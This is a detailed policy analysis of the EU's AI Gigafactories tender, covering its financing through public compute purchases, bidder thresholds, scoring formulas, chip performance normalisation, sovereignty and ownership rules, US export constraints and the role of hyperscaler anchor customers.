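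### Borrowing against the contract

A company that wants to build a €1 billion computing centre but has no customers is a risky borrower. The bank cannot tell whether anyone will rent its computers, and if the company fails, the chips the bank could seize will already have lost much of their value. A five-year order from the EU and a national government reduces this risk. The buyers are very unlikely to default and the price is fixed in advance, so the bank can count on part of the centre's income before construction starts. The tender, as quoted by Open Future, describes this benefit as "exceptional revenue predictability".

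But the order can support only part of the borrowing. At an interest rate of 8%, again for illustration, payments of €20 million a quarter for five years would repay a loan of about €330 million, or 28% of the €1.18 billion of equipment in the worked example. This assumes that the consortium spends none of the public money on electricity or staff. Other customers, or investors willing to lend or invest without a guarantee, would have to cover the rest of the equipment and the whole of the building.

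The timing reduces the value of the order further. At the same 8%, the €400 million of Phase 1 payments is worth about €290 million on the day of signing, because the first payment may come almost two years later and the last more than six. In its FAQ, EuroHPC JU promised to include the project's cost of capital in the calculation, so that a purchase would be worth as much as a grant, and mentioned the possibility of payment in advance against a bank guarantee. But the budget rules in the tender apply the 17% limit directly to the purchase cost and do not adjust it for the delay. On these terms, a purchase commitment is worth roughly a quarter less to a consortium than a grant of the same size paid at signature.

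The delay in payment is meant to protect the public. If the centre opens late, costs twice as much as planned or fails its audit, the consortium and its lenders bear the loss.

The consortium must supply the public hours at the price it offered, even if electricity becomes more expensive. Public buyers must keep paying that price even if the market price of computing falls, as it tends to when new chips come out, and the equipment may be five years old by the end. This protects the consortium on its public sales. In Phase 2, the public price per unit of performance cannot exceed the price in the original bid.

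The specifications say that the public pays for services "procured and available", which suggests that it would pay even for unused hours, but the June slides refer to services "delivered". A lender would much prefer the first wording, because its loan would be safe even if universities and ministries were slow to use the machine. The slides also say that public buyers may resell their hours, which gives them some protection against buying too many.

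Most of the demand risk stays with the investors, who have to find customers for the capacity that the public sector does not buy. In the example with a price of €2 an hour, that is 89% of the total. AI data centres often solve this problem with one very large customer, such as a leading AI laboratory. *Built for purpose*, a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung before the tender, argued that such a customer is harder to find in Europe and that a gigafactory would probably need many smaller ones. The gigafactory would also have to offer them software, training and expert help to compete with private companies that rent out AI chips. This is plausible, and the tender also emphasises managed services. But a hundred small customers with short contracts are worth less to a bank than one large customer with a long contract, even if they use the same number of hours.

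Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, could have been the large customer, but it has been arranging its own computing capacity. According to Techzine, it announced a $1.2 billion data centre investment in Sweden in February and raised hundreds of millions of euros for a facility at the end of March. When critics asked who would use the gigafactories, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the plan was about "sovereign compute" as well as raw computing power, because European industry wanted its data to be fully protected under European law. Some companies surely want this, and hospitals and public offices may need it. Regnier gave a reason they might prefer a gigafactory, but did not say how many hours of computing they would buy or at what price.

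Investors also bear a risk from the expansion. A bidder must submit a binding plan for reaching full scale, but the EU's part of Phase 2 is only an estimate. The 12-month deadline starts only when the money is available, so the consortium does not have to expand without it. But the consortium may already have paid for land, buildings and a power connection large enough for the full centre. If the second order never comes, it has to earn back those costs from a machine less than half the planned size.

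### Whether the public money "unlocks" anything

The Commission announced that the initiative is "expected to unlock" at least €20 billion of private investment, according to the text reproduced on Austria's European Research Area portal. That figure is an expectation about private money, whereas the headlines were about Brussels releasing €5 billion.

The public money is meant to "de-risk and crowd in private investment", according to the European Commission's web page, alongside financing from the European Investment Bank and national budgets. The Commission answers the objection that the money is too small or too late by saying that it was never meant to pay for construction. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) calls it "a catalyst rather than the full financing package".

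This is a fair description of the method. A guaranteed order from a reliable buyer makes a project easier to finance, and can do so even if the order doesn't pay for most of the project. In the worked example, the Phase 1 order would support a loan for more than a quarter of the equipment, which could decide whether a project with some other customers goes ahead.

A consortium with plenty of customers could probably borrow without the EU, as Mistral has done, so the public order would buy useful computing time but bring in no extra investment. A consortium with hardly any customers would still be too risky to lend to after the public had bought its share. Only projects between these two would need the order to get a loan, and nobody will know how many there are until the bidders show their loan agreements. The order also matters less to a larger centre. If a consortium spent €4 billion on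 equipment in Phase 1, the EU's €200 million would be 5% of the cost, and the project would be unlikely to depend on it.

The firm €1 billion in the current budget is also far too little to bring in the expected €20 billion of private money. At the Commission's full ratio of 17%, it corresponds to €5.9 billion of equipment across all seven projects. Member states would match the €1 billion, so public purchases would cover €2 billion of the equipment and private money the remaining €3.9 billion, about a fifth of the private total expected. To raise the other four-fifths before the EU adopts its next budget, consortia would have to persuade their lenders to rely on public orders that nobody yet has the authority to sign.

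## What bidders must build and how bids are scored

To win one of these orders, a consortium has to offer a centre above a minimum size, show that it has the experience and money to build it, and score higher than its rivals in the same lot. EuroHPC JU sets the minimum size in H100-equivalents and in IT load, the electrical power available for the computing equipment:

| | Lot 1, medium-scale | Lot 2, large-scale |
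|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 capacity | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Phase 1 IT load (a guide only) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Full capacity, Phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Full IT load, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |

The full capacities are just over three and four times JUPITER's. A bid that falls short on computing capacity in either phase is excluded, but a bidder may fall short of the power requirement if it justifies why a lower IT load is enough.

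Many bidders could probably do so, since the newest chips do far more work per watt. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a one-gigawatt data centre to hold up to 3,557 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about 280 kW per rack. Each rack has 72 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 520 H100s, so a Lot 1 centre could reach 75,000 H100-equivalents with 144 racks and about 40 MW, a third of the required power. The 120 MW figure suits much older equipment, since it allows 1.6 kW per H100-equivalent, a little more than an actual H100 needs with its share of the server. EuroHPC JU may want room for growth, since a 120 MW site filled with Vera Rubin racks would hold about 223,000 H100-equivalents.

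Bidders must also show that 85–90% of the power from the grid will reach the computers, so 120 MW of IT load needs a grid connection of 133–141 MW. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, describes a Spanish-Portuguese proposal that would start at 54 MW with an option to expand to 179 MW, which would be enough for Lot 2.

### How other chips count

Bidders may install any accelerator, and the higher its score against the H100, the fewer they have to buy. These are some of the scores, with the approximate number of chips that a Lot 1 centre would need:

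| Chip | Score | For 25,000 | For 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 10,800 | 32,300 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 7,500 | 22,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 (in a 72-chip rack) | 4.55 | 5,500 | 16,500 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 3,700 | 11,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (in a 72-chip rack) | 7.26 | 3,400 | 10,300 |

The score combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the speed of its memory. AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. For each of seven number formats, from 32 bits down to 4, the method uses this formula:

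P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

C is the chip's arithmetic speed. M is the arithmetic speed its memory could support, assuming the chip reuses each piece of data many times. The slower of the two has more effect on P, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory scores poorly. EuroHPC JU then takes a weighted average, giving 37.5% to the two 8-bit formats combined, 35% to the two 16-bit formats, 22.5% to the two 4-bit formats and 5% to the 32-bit format.

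For example, Nvidia's published figures for the H100 give a C of 1,979 trillion operations a second and an M of 1,675 trillion in the 8-bit formats, which makes P about 907. P is about 454 in the 16-bit formats, 58 in the 32-bit one, and zero for 4-bit numbers, which the H100's AI circuits do not support. The weighted average is about 502, almost exactly EuroHPC JU's baseline of 501.08. A chip with twice that average counts as two H100s.

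Newer chips support 4-bit numbers, which raises their score. A B200 counts as 3.2 H100s but is only about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains a model in 16-bit formats would therefore get less computing power from 75,000 H100-equivalents made up of B200s than from 75,000 actual H100s. The score also does not account for the network between the chips, which large training jobs depend on.

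EuroHPC JU concedes that any such measure "involves technical compromises", but bidders must accept the method without challenge. If a chip is not on the list, the bidder calculates its score from the manufacturer's data, and independent experts check the result. This could put the bidder at a disadvantage, because it must use speeds that the chip can sustain, whereas the H100 baseline matches Nvidia's peak figures.

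### One site, several sites or several countries

A consortium can put its whole centre on one site, divide it between sites in one country, or spread it over several countries with one site in each. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2. Lot 2 requires a total of at least 100,000, and other sites may supply the rest. EuroHPC JU gives the example of a project with 75,000 chips in one member state and 50,000 in another, which qualifies for Lot 2.

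The sites must operate as one facility under a single management and business model. If they are all in one country, the EU buys computing time only at the largest. In a cross-border project, it can also buy time at a smaller site if that site has a very fast fibre link to the main one and performs an essential function, such as backup or specialised processing. A cross-border bid can earn a higher impact score if it would strengthen AI research and business in more countries.

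However, the rules for these projects contradict each other. EuroHPC JU's guidance for scoring the computing infrastructure requires one site in a Lot 2 project to reach 100,000 chips on its own, but no site in its own example does. An annex on multi-site bids adds that only sites "that have the scale of an AIGF" count towards the scale score. In the annex's example, a project has sites with 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips, and only the first two count. Under that rule, the project with 75,000 and 50,000 chips would get credit for 75,000 and score zero for its Phase 2 scale. If all 125,000 counted, it would get 10 points out of 25. EuroHPC JU did not change the call documents when it moved the Lot 1 deadline on 5 November, so a consortium planning such a project would be wise to ask which rule applies.

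### Three layers of service

EuroHPC JU sorts the services of a gigafactory into three layers, for users with different amounts of expertise:

- **Layer 1** is direct access to the chips, storage and network, with software to schedule jobs. It suits large research institutes and companies whose own AI teams want to install their own software.
- **Layer 2** is a managed platform for building AI, with programming tools already in place and systems that keep track of experiments and models. It suits scientists and developers who want to train or fine-tune a model without running the machine underneath.
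- **Layer 3** consists of finished AI services, such as ready-to-use models, translation, document analysis and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. It suits public administrations and small firms that have no AI developers.

In the first contract, the public buyers split their hours equally between Layer 2 and Layer 3 if the centre is in Lot 1. If it is in Lot 2, they take 60% in Layer 2 and 40% in Layer 3. They may depart from this mix by up to 10% in that contract and can change it in later ones. Layer 1 hours count towards the Layer 2 share and are charged at the Layer 2 price, so a research group that wants only bare chips still pays the managed-platform price.

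The split applies to hours, and an hour of Layer 3 will normally cost more. In one of EuroHPC JU's examples, a chip costs €2.50 an hour in Layer 2 and €3.50 in Layer 3. At those prices, Layer 3 would take 58% of the public money in a Lot 1 centre. Much of that would pay for running finished models, although in Paris von der Leyen had presented the gigafactories mainly as places to train new ones.

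### Entry tests

A bid first has to pass several tests of eligibility and capacity. The host country must have formally promised its share of the money, and the consortium must meet the EU's rules on ownership and control. Its members need a combined average turnover of more than €200 million a year over the last three financial years. In the three years before the deadline, they must also have:

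- built at least one AI facility or data centre with an IT load of 5 MW
- operated and maintained one of at least that size
- earned at least €5 million in total from AI infrastructure services for a varied group of customers.

EuroHPC JU adds up the resources of all the companies in a bid, including subcontractors, so a new company with no record of its own can qualify through its partners. A partner that contributes its technical experience must do the corresponding part of the work.

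These requirements are low for a project of this size. The finished Lot 1 centre needs 24 times the power of the 5 MW facility, and EuroHPC JU's minimum cost estimate of €4 billion is 20 times the required turnover. The tests will keep out start-ups without established partners, but not companies that have never built anything close to a gigafactory. Evaluators will have to use the scoring to separate those companies from more experienced bidders.

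### The quality score

Between five and seven independent technical experts and three to six financial experts advise EuroHPC JU's evaluation committee on each bid. The quality score, X1, has three parts. Each has a maximum of 100 points, and every line within it has its own pass mark:

| Part and weight | Criterion | Maximum | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, 40% | Objectives and technical quality | 8 | 5 |
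| | Workplan | 8 | 5 |
| | Location and site | 8 | 5 |
| | Power supply | 8 | 5 |
| | Computing equipment and network | 8 | 5 |
| | Quality of service and security | 15 | 9 |
| | Reliable and secure supply of chips and other parts | 8 | 4 |
| | Sustainability, including energy and water use | 10 | 5 |
| | Experience and management of the consortium | 12 | 7 |
| | Performance benchmarks | 15 | 10 |
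| Impact, 20% | Effect on European AI and skills | 40 | 25 |
| | EU added value, including technological sovereignty | 60 | 35 |
| Finance, 40% | Investors' commitments | 25 | 15 |
| | Business model and market strategy | 25 | 15 |
| | Financial plan and costs | 40 | 25 |
| | Risk management and room to grow | 10 | 5 |

A bid also needs 60 points in each part and 60 overall, but these thresholds make no difference because the pass marks within each part already add up to exactly 60. A bid that misses any one of those pass marks is rejected, however well it scores on the rest.

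The benchmark line looks especially risky for bidders, because whether a bid passes depends on its rivals' results. Bidders must report how fast their planned machines would train and run well-known AI models. The best result on each test within a lot gets full points, and the others get points in proportion. The pass mark is 10 out of 15, so a bid that averages less than two-thirds of the best results fails, even if it meets every minimum size. Some tests measure total output, such as the number of training samples a machine processes per second. One very large or very fast bid could therefore eliminate several smaller ones and leave EuroHPC JU with fewer acceptable bids than it wants.

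For the site and power criteria, bidders need evidence of control over the land, progress with permits, grid connection studies and around 48–72 hours of backup power. Under the numerical guide for sustainability, a centre is "excellent" on energy efficiency if it uses at most 10% more electricity than its computing equipment alone, and "poor" if it uses over 25% more. The guide also covers water, renewable power, heat reuse and the ability to postpone work when the grid is under strain.

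The financial experts concentrate on Phase 1. They look for signed contracts, binding letters or term sheets from investors, signs of customer interest, and a five-year calculation of all costs, including the effect of a 20% change in energy prices. For Phase 2, bidders must assume that the EU will pay the full estimated amount and that member states will match it. An expansion plan can therefore appear financially sound even if it would fail without money from the next EU budget.

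EU added value has 60 points, more than any other line, but it can contribute at most six of the 100 points in the final score. It falls under impact, which makes up a fifth of the quality score, and the quality score makes up half of the final score. However, security and control over operations also count in the technical part.

### Points for scale and service

The second score, X2, has up to 50 points for scale and 50 for services. For Phase 1 in Lot 1, EuroHPC JU calculates the scale points as P = 0.0008A − 15, where A is the number of H100-equivalents:

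- With 25,000, P = 20 − 15 = 5 points.
- With 40,000, P = 32 − 15 = 17 points.
- With 50,000, P = 40 − 15 = 25 points, the maximum.

A bidder that meets only the minimum gets a fifth of the available points, and one that doubles it gets them all. Chips beyond 50,000 H100-equivalents earn nothing more. The other formulas also run from 5 points to 25:

| | Formula | 5 points | 25 points | Units per extra point |
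|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, Phase 1 | 0.0008A − 15 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| Lot 1, Phase 2 | 0.0008A − 55 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 1,250 |
| Lot 2, Phase 1 | A/1,500 − 65/3 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 1,500 |
| Lot 2, Phase 2 | 0.0002A − 15 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |

For Phase 2, A is the total number of H100-equivalents, including those from Phase 1.

The choice of chip can decide whether a bid meets the Phase 1 minimum. A Lot 1 bidder with 7,000 B200s would have 22,400 H100-equivalents and fall short. With 7,000 Rubins, it would have 50,890 and receive all 25 points. Better chips can also raise the benchmark and price scores, so a bidder with early access to them has an advantage on all three scores.

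The caps limit the reward for very large projects. Lockwood describes a French plan, from a consortium led by the cloud company Scaleway, to eventually build 288,000 H100-equivalents. France has signed up for a medium-scale project, and in Lot 1 only the first 100,000 would count towards the score. Scaleway and its partners might still build the rest for commercial customers, but the extra capacity would not help them win.

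Bidders earn the Phase 2 points with an expansion plan that binds them only if the public money for it arrives. A consortium can therefore gain up to 25 points for a full-scale centre it may never have to build. This gives bidders a reason to promise a large expansion, even if they doubt that the next EU budget will pay its share.

For services, experts award up to 25 points for Layers 1 and 2 together and up to 25 for Layer 3. They consider how much of the work of developing and using AI the services cover, how easy they are for non-experts to use, and how well they fit the needs of public bodies. A bidder that cannot show how it will offer Layer 3 from opening day loses a large part of these points.

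### The price score

The third score, X3, compares the prices bidders offer to the public buyers. EuroHPC JU divides the hourly price of a chip by its H100 score, so that a fast chip can cost more per hour without a penalty. For example, a Rubin at €14.54 an hour has a normalised price of €2, because it counts as 7.27 H100s. Each bidder prices Layer 2 and Layer 3 separately, and EuroHPC JU combines the prices in the proportions that the public will buy. If a centre has several kinds of chip, EuroHPC JU averages their prices, weighted by the number and performance of each kind.

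The lowest combined price in the lot gets 100 points. Every other bid gets:

X3 = 100 × lowest price / bidder's price

If the lowest price is €2 and another bidder asks €2.50, the second bidder gets 80 points.

In June, EuroHPC JU planned to ask for prices covering both phases. The tender requires firm prices only for Phase 1, since bidders cannot know what the chips of Phase 2 will cost. For later contracts, EuroHPC JU will update the normalised price with a formula:

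New price = 0.8 × original price × change in producer prices × change in AI rental prices + 0.2 × original price

The producer prices are Eurostat's figures for electronics and energy, weighted equally. The rental prices are what cloud companies charge for three current chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If producer prices rose by 10% and rental prices fell by 40%, the new price would be 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.728 of the original, a cut of 27%. If rental prices stayed the same, the formula would raise the price by 8%, though the ceiling on Phase 2 prices would presumably prevent this.

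### The final score

EuroHPC JU combines the three scores as follows:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

Suppose two Lot 1 bids each have a quality score of 75 and earn 40 points for services. The first plans the smallest permitted centre in both phases and offers the lowest price. The second plans a centre large enough to reach the scoring caps and charges 25% more.

| | Smallest centre, lowest price | Largest scoring centre, 25% dearer |
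|---|---|---|
| Quality (X1) | 75 | 75 |
| Scale and service (X2) | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| Price (X3) | 100 | 80 |
| Final score | 37.5 + 12.5 + 25 = 75 | 37.5 + 22.5 + 20 = 80 |

The larger centre wins by five points. It could charge up to two-thirds more than its rival before the bids tied. EuroHPC JU breaks ties by quality score first, then by price.

Quality has the largest weight, but it may separate the bids less than its weight suggests. Every bid still in the competition has at least 60 points for quality, so quality can make a difference of at most 20 points between two final scores. Scale can make a difference of 10. Price has no pass mark, and a bid at twice the lowest price loses 12.5 points.

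A discount may also be a cheaper way to gain points than a larger centre. A Lot 1 bidder gains five final points by doubling its Phase 1 capacity from 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. This would take about 48 more Vera Rubin racks, or nearly $440 million at the $9.1 million per rack that Wccftech reports. A bidder whose price is 25% above the lowest could gain the same five points by cutting its price to match. On a public order of €200 million, it would have to supply a quarter more hours for the same money, worth €50 million at its old price. This comparison makes the discount look better than it is, because extra racks would bring in money from other customers and the lower price would carry over into Phase 2. But a consortium short of customers would probably find the discount easier to finance. EuroHPC JU can reject a bid with an abnormally low price.

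Bidders gain very little by opening early. EuroHPC JU wants advanced chips available "as early as possible", but none of the formulas includes the opening date. A consortium that could open in nine months instead of the permitted 18 would gain mainly under the workplan criterion, whose eight points add at most 1.6 points to the final score.

EuroHPC JU's governing board makes the final choice from a ranking for each lot, but it can select a project only if the host country has committed funding for Phase 1. If a country can pay for only one project, its second-best bid loses, and a lower-scoring bid from another country may win instead. Bids that pass but do not win go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the board can extend by up to another 12. If the EU finds more money in that time, it will offer contracts to the best of them.

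## Sovereignty rules, American chips and American customers

The Commission justifies the gigafactories partly by Europe's dependence on foreign technology, so it matters who may own, run and use them. For the tender, EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and to keep "autonomous control and oversight" of each centre. Control is much easier to achieve than mastery, because European companies can already own and run a large data centre but for now have to buy the best accelerators from abroad. According to Open Future's *Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on AI Gigafactories* (2025), the Commission and the European Investment Bank accepted this dependence in the memorandum they signed in December 2025. The memorandum required European-led consortia so that the infrastructure would be "a sovereign asset" even with imported GPUs.

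### Who controls the company

Every bidder must appoint a coordinator, a lead company that directs the project's strategy and operation. EuroHPC JU requires the coordinator to be an EU company controlled by EU entities or citizens. A consortium appoints one of its members, and a special purpose vehicle appoints either itself or one of its shareholders. The coordinator needs real decision-making power and cannot just handle the paperwork.

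EuroHPC JU defines control as "decisive influence", whether it comes from legal rights or exists only in practice. An EU agency traces ownership through every layer to the final owners. If an American firm owned 70% of a Dutch holding company that owned 60% of a Spanish coordinator, the coordinator would fail the test even though its majority shareholder is Dutch. A foreign company can also have control without a majority, through vetoes, board seats, loans or commercial ties. If one American customer provided most of a coordinator's income, the agency could in principle treat that as control.

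The rules are looser for the rest of the consortium. The hosting entity, which houses and operates the machine, must be an EU company with its facilities in the EU, but its definition sets no ownership requirement. The other members can come from many countries outside the EU. The eligibility rules therefore seem to allow a European coordinator with a small stake to lead a vehicle owned mostly by American investors, as long as the investors give the coordinator the necessary powers. An American company's German subsidiary could perhaps be the host, though it would have trouble showing that American law could not reach the centre.

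Bidders must also report financial contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over the previous three years. The EU can prohibit an award to a company if foreign subsidies have distorted competition. These rules give the EU some protection against bidders that are legally European but rely on a foreign government's money.

### Data and daily operation

Foreign governments can still interfere with a gigafactory whose coordinator is under European control, because some countries apply their laws to companies and data beyond their borders. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. EuroHPC JU wants the core of a gigafactory to be "immune" from such interference.

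It therefore requires the consortium to store and process all data from the centre's core activities inside the EU, under the law of a member state. This includes logs, metadata and telemetry (readings that machines automatically send about their own operation). These records can be sensitive even if they contain nothing from the user's files. For example, a log may show which company trained a model, for how long and on how many chips.

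Staff of the host or the coordinator must do the critical work, and must do it in the EU. This work covers running the hardware and the cloud software, system administration, maintenance, and recovery after a failure. Anyone with administrator access can usually see or stop almost anything on a machine, so this rule probably does more for European control than the building's location.

EuroHPC JU prohibits consortia from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. This ban alone would not exclude an American company's European subsidiary, because the subsidiary is established in the EU. But the bidder would have to show that the American parent could not compromise the EU's exclusive jurisdiction.

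A gigafactory can also take on defence-related research or simulations of critical infrastructure if it has stronger physical and digital security. It does not have to be able to handle classified information.

### The public governance body

The public buyers own no part of a gigafactory, so they cannot vote as shareholders to stop its owners from selling it. Instead, each project has a public governance body. According to the slides for EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), this body has one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority buying computing time, so it would have two members if only one country backs the project.

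The consortium needs the body's approval before it can:

- make a substantial change to the project's legal or financial structure, or to who controls it
- significantly change the purpose of the centre
- give access to a customer from outside the EU who might raise concerns about the EU's interests, autonomy or security.

The governance body could block an American cloud company from buying a gigafactory during the contract. It also monitors who uses the gigafactory and how the consortium screens them, but on these matters it can only suggest improvements.

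These powers come with the framework contract, which lasts six and a half years, but the building and its power connection will last much longer. Once the contracts end, the EU and the host country would have to rely on ordinary law, such as national rules on foreign investment, unless they had signed new contracts.

### Requirements, expectations and encouragement

Some of the sovereignty rules are much firmer than others. EuroHPC JU rejects bids that do not meet its minimum requirements, but it expresses several of its aims only as things that bidders "should" do:

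| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| EU-controlled coordinator | Required for eligibility |
| Host and facilities in the EU | Required for eligibility |
| Core data and critical operations in the EU | Required, and experts score the arrangements |
| Screening of all users | Required, and experts score the arrangements |
| Plan for adding European software | Required, and experts score the plan |
| European-controlled software in use by year 4 | Expected |
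| Plan to widen the customer base | Expected |
| European chips | Encouraged |

The software "stack" is the layers of programs between the chips and the user, including the cloud system that divides the machine among customers and the tools they use to build and run AI models. EuroHPC JU expects each centre to have a stack based in Europe and under European control by the fourth year after opening, and preferably earlier. However, one of the scoring criteria calls this an "elective development", which suggests that a consortium could miss the date without breaking a minimum requirement.

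The date is also late, since a centre could run on American cloud software for four of the five years the first public order covers.

EuroHPC JU wants the stack to use open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, wherever it performs well enough. Much of the leading open-source AI software is also American. The specifications mention Kubernetes and TensorFlow, which Google developed, and PyTorch, which came from Facebook. Depending on such software is less of a problem than depending on a closed product, because a European company can keep using and modifying the code even if the original developer abandons it. But the consortium would still depend on the chipmaker for much of the software closest to the chips.

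On hardware, EuroHPC JU asks for much less. Bidders "may" propose to add European-designed chips gradually, if they think these are mature and competitive enough. EuroHPC JU encourages them to consider doing so by Phase 2, but a consortium that never buys a European chip can still win. European technology helps a bid under the EU added value criterion, which has little weight in the final score.

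This treats the consortia sensibly, since a centre with uncompetitive chips would struggle to attract customers. But it leaves chip supply as the weakest part of the sovereignty plan, because the rules can give European companies control over a machine while doing little to help Europe build future ones without American suppliers.

### Companies from outside the EU

EuroHPC JU could have limited the competition to European companies. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement does not apply to the tender, and the amended regulation allows restrictions on foreign companies that threaten the EU's strategic interests or security. But EuroHPC JU decided that the EU market might not have everything needed to set up and run a gigafactory. It opened the tender, for both consortium members and subcontractors, to companies from:

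- the states that participate in EuroHPC
- countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes
- members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea
- countries with certain technology partnerships with the EU, including members of Pax Silica.

In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led international initiative on AI. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), one of the initiative's main architects, the American official Jacob Helberg, wants it to promote "innovation sovereignty". He contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", which he argued would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. Seven publicly supported computing centres intended to make Europe less dependent on American ones look rather like the duplication he described. The EU launched the tender about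 a month after joining Pax Silica.

European AI companies had asked for stricter rules. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 of them, made its requests in a letter of 2 March 2026, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. It asked EuroHPC JU to assess whether a non-European hyperscaler in a consortium would create a "structural" dependency, and to exclude any consortium in which such a company had a dominant or controlling position.

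The tender only partly meets this demand. A hyperscaler cannot be the coordinator or control it, and the governance body can prevent a later takeover. But EuroHPC JU allows hyperscalers to participate because they can help a centre open quickly and become commercially viable, especially in Phase 1. EuroHPC JU checks who controls the coordinator, while the Forum wanted it to examine the balance of power in the whole consortium. An American company that supplied the cloud software and bought much of the capacity could be very influential without controlling the coordinator in the legal sense.

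### The chipmakers' letters and the trade deal

The American chips are part of a wider agreement between the EU and the United States, set out in a joint statement on trade in August 2025. According to *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) in the South China Morning Post, the statement included $40 billion of American AI chips for the EU and security standards to prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern". In return for access to the chips, the EU would help keep the technology away from countries such as China.

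The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes the Commission's letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to this deal. A letter of intent normally states plans, so each consortium will still need to negotiate a purchase contract. A consortium may buy from suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries", and may reserve part of its orders for European start-ups.

The letters could still be useful because the newest accelerators are scarce, and a consortium with 18 months to open cannot wait behind larger customers. EuroHPC JU also scores how well each bidder has secured its supply chain, and bidders can submit their own letters of intent with chipmakers as evidence. It also considers whether they have avoided dependence on a single supplier. The Commission's list includes three companies, so a consortium has at least some choice.

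The gigafactories would help the EU reach the $40 billion, but could not do so alone. At the exchange rate in the Associated Press report on the tender, $40 billion is about €35 billion. The seven projects need about €29.4 billion of computing equipment to qualify for the full €5 billion from the EU. Some of that would go on networks, storage and cooling, so even if every accelerator were American, spending on them would fall well short of €35 billion.

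### American restrictions on the chips

The United States restricts who may receive and use its most advanced AI chips. At the June 2026 information session, EuroHPC JU told companies that it planned to require any consortium with American chips to guarantee in the contract that the gigafactory would comply with "any restrictions imposed by the USA" on their use, in line with the joint statement. The consortium would be allowed to use the chips only in its own gigafactory and could not transfer them without the public buyers' agreement.

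The first of these duties is hard to reconcile with immunity from foreign law. A US restriction on a machine in France or Spain is a clear example of a foreign law with effects beyond its own territory. The clause also had no obvious time limit. If the United States introduced a new restriction after the centre opened, the consortium would have to comply under its contract with the EU.

Often the two sets of rules would not conflict. If Washington barred a company with links to the Chinese military from using the chips, a gigafactory would probably have turned that company away already. Conflicts would be more likely if the United States:

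- demanded usage logs to check who was using the chips, although the EU requires the consortium to protect those logs from foreign access
- barred a customer that the European governments considered harmless.

The tender's wording leaves some room for compromise. In several places, EuroHPC JU requires protection only against "undue" or "unauthorised" interference, and it could argue that restrictions the EU has accepted in a trade deal are neither. One of the tender's strictest passages requires that data not be subject to court orders, security demands or technology restrictions from "ineligible third countries". The United States is eligible as an OECD member, so the passage, read literally, protects a gigafactory's data from China but not from the United States. Other passages cover the laws of all non-EU countries, so a consortium could not safely rely on this reading.

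The June slides had no legal force. The final specifications include "export control compliance" in the supply-chain score but name no country there. They leave contractual duties to a model framework contract, which bidders accept when they submit a tender. The clause on American restrictions binds a winner only if that contract contains it.

Even without the clause, a gigafactory would still be subject to American influence. Each consortium needs spare parts for its first chips and thousands of new chips for Phase 2, and the United States could stop those exports. A second source of competitive chips could protect a consortium from an export ban in a way that European staff and data centres cannot. The tender encourages consortia to look for such a source in Europe but does not require it.

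### Hyperscalers as anchor customers

A gigafactory also needs customers for the capacity that the public sector does not buy. EuroHPC JU allows a consortium to sign up global companies, including hyperscalers, as commercial anchor customers. These customers can run their part of the machine themselves and sell services on it to their own users. Those services are exempt from the sovereignty and data residency conditions that apply to the rest of the centre. The anchor customer is responsible for the data in its own part, while the consortium must prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the shared infrastructure.

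Suppose a hospital buys an AI service from an American cloud company that rents chips in a gigafactory. The building is in the EU, a European company leads the project and European staff maintain the machine. But the hospital's contract is with the American company, which may be able to access the hospital's data and may have to obey American orders to hand it over. If the hospital bought the service directly from the gigafactory, the stricter rules would apply. A customer therefore cannot assume that a service is sovereign just because it runs in a gigafactory.

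The sovereignty conditions do not limit the share of a machine that anchor customers may rent. In the earlier example of a large Phase 1 project priced at €2 an hour, public buyers received 11% of the capacity. A few hyperscalers could rent most of the other 89%, although evaluators might mark the bid down or decide that the commercial ties gave one of the hyperscalers control over the coordinator.

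User screening has no such exception. The consortium must check the final users of the entire machine, including the customers of any hyperscaler that rents part of it. Cloud companies have many customers and do not usually want to reveal their identities to a landlord that may also be a competitor. If the consortium enforced the rule strictly, some hyperscalers might prefer to use their own data centres.

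Screening can prevent a hostile government or a sanctioned company from using the chips, but it doesn't protect a European user's data from the cloud company that supplies the service.

The EuroHPC JU specifications describe the centres as "open to a global user base", subject to screening. EuroHPC JU appeared stricter in June, when its slides limited access to users from "like-minded countries". Its launch press release mentioned public and private users in the states participating in EuroHPC.

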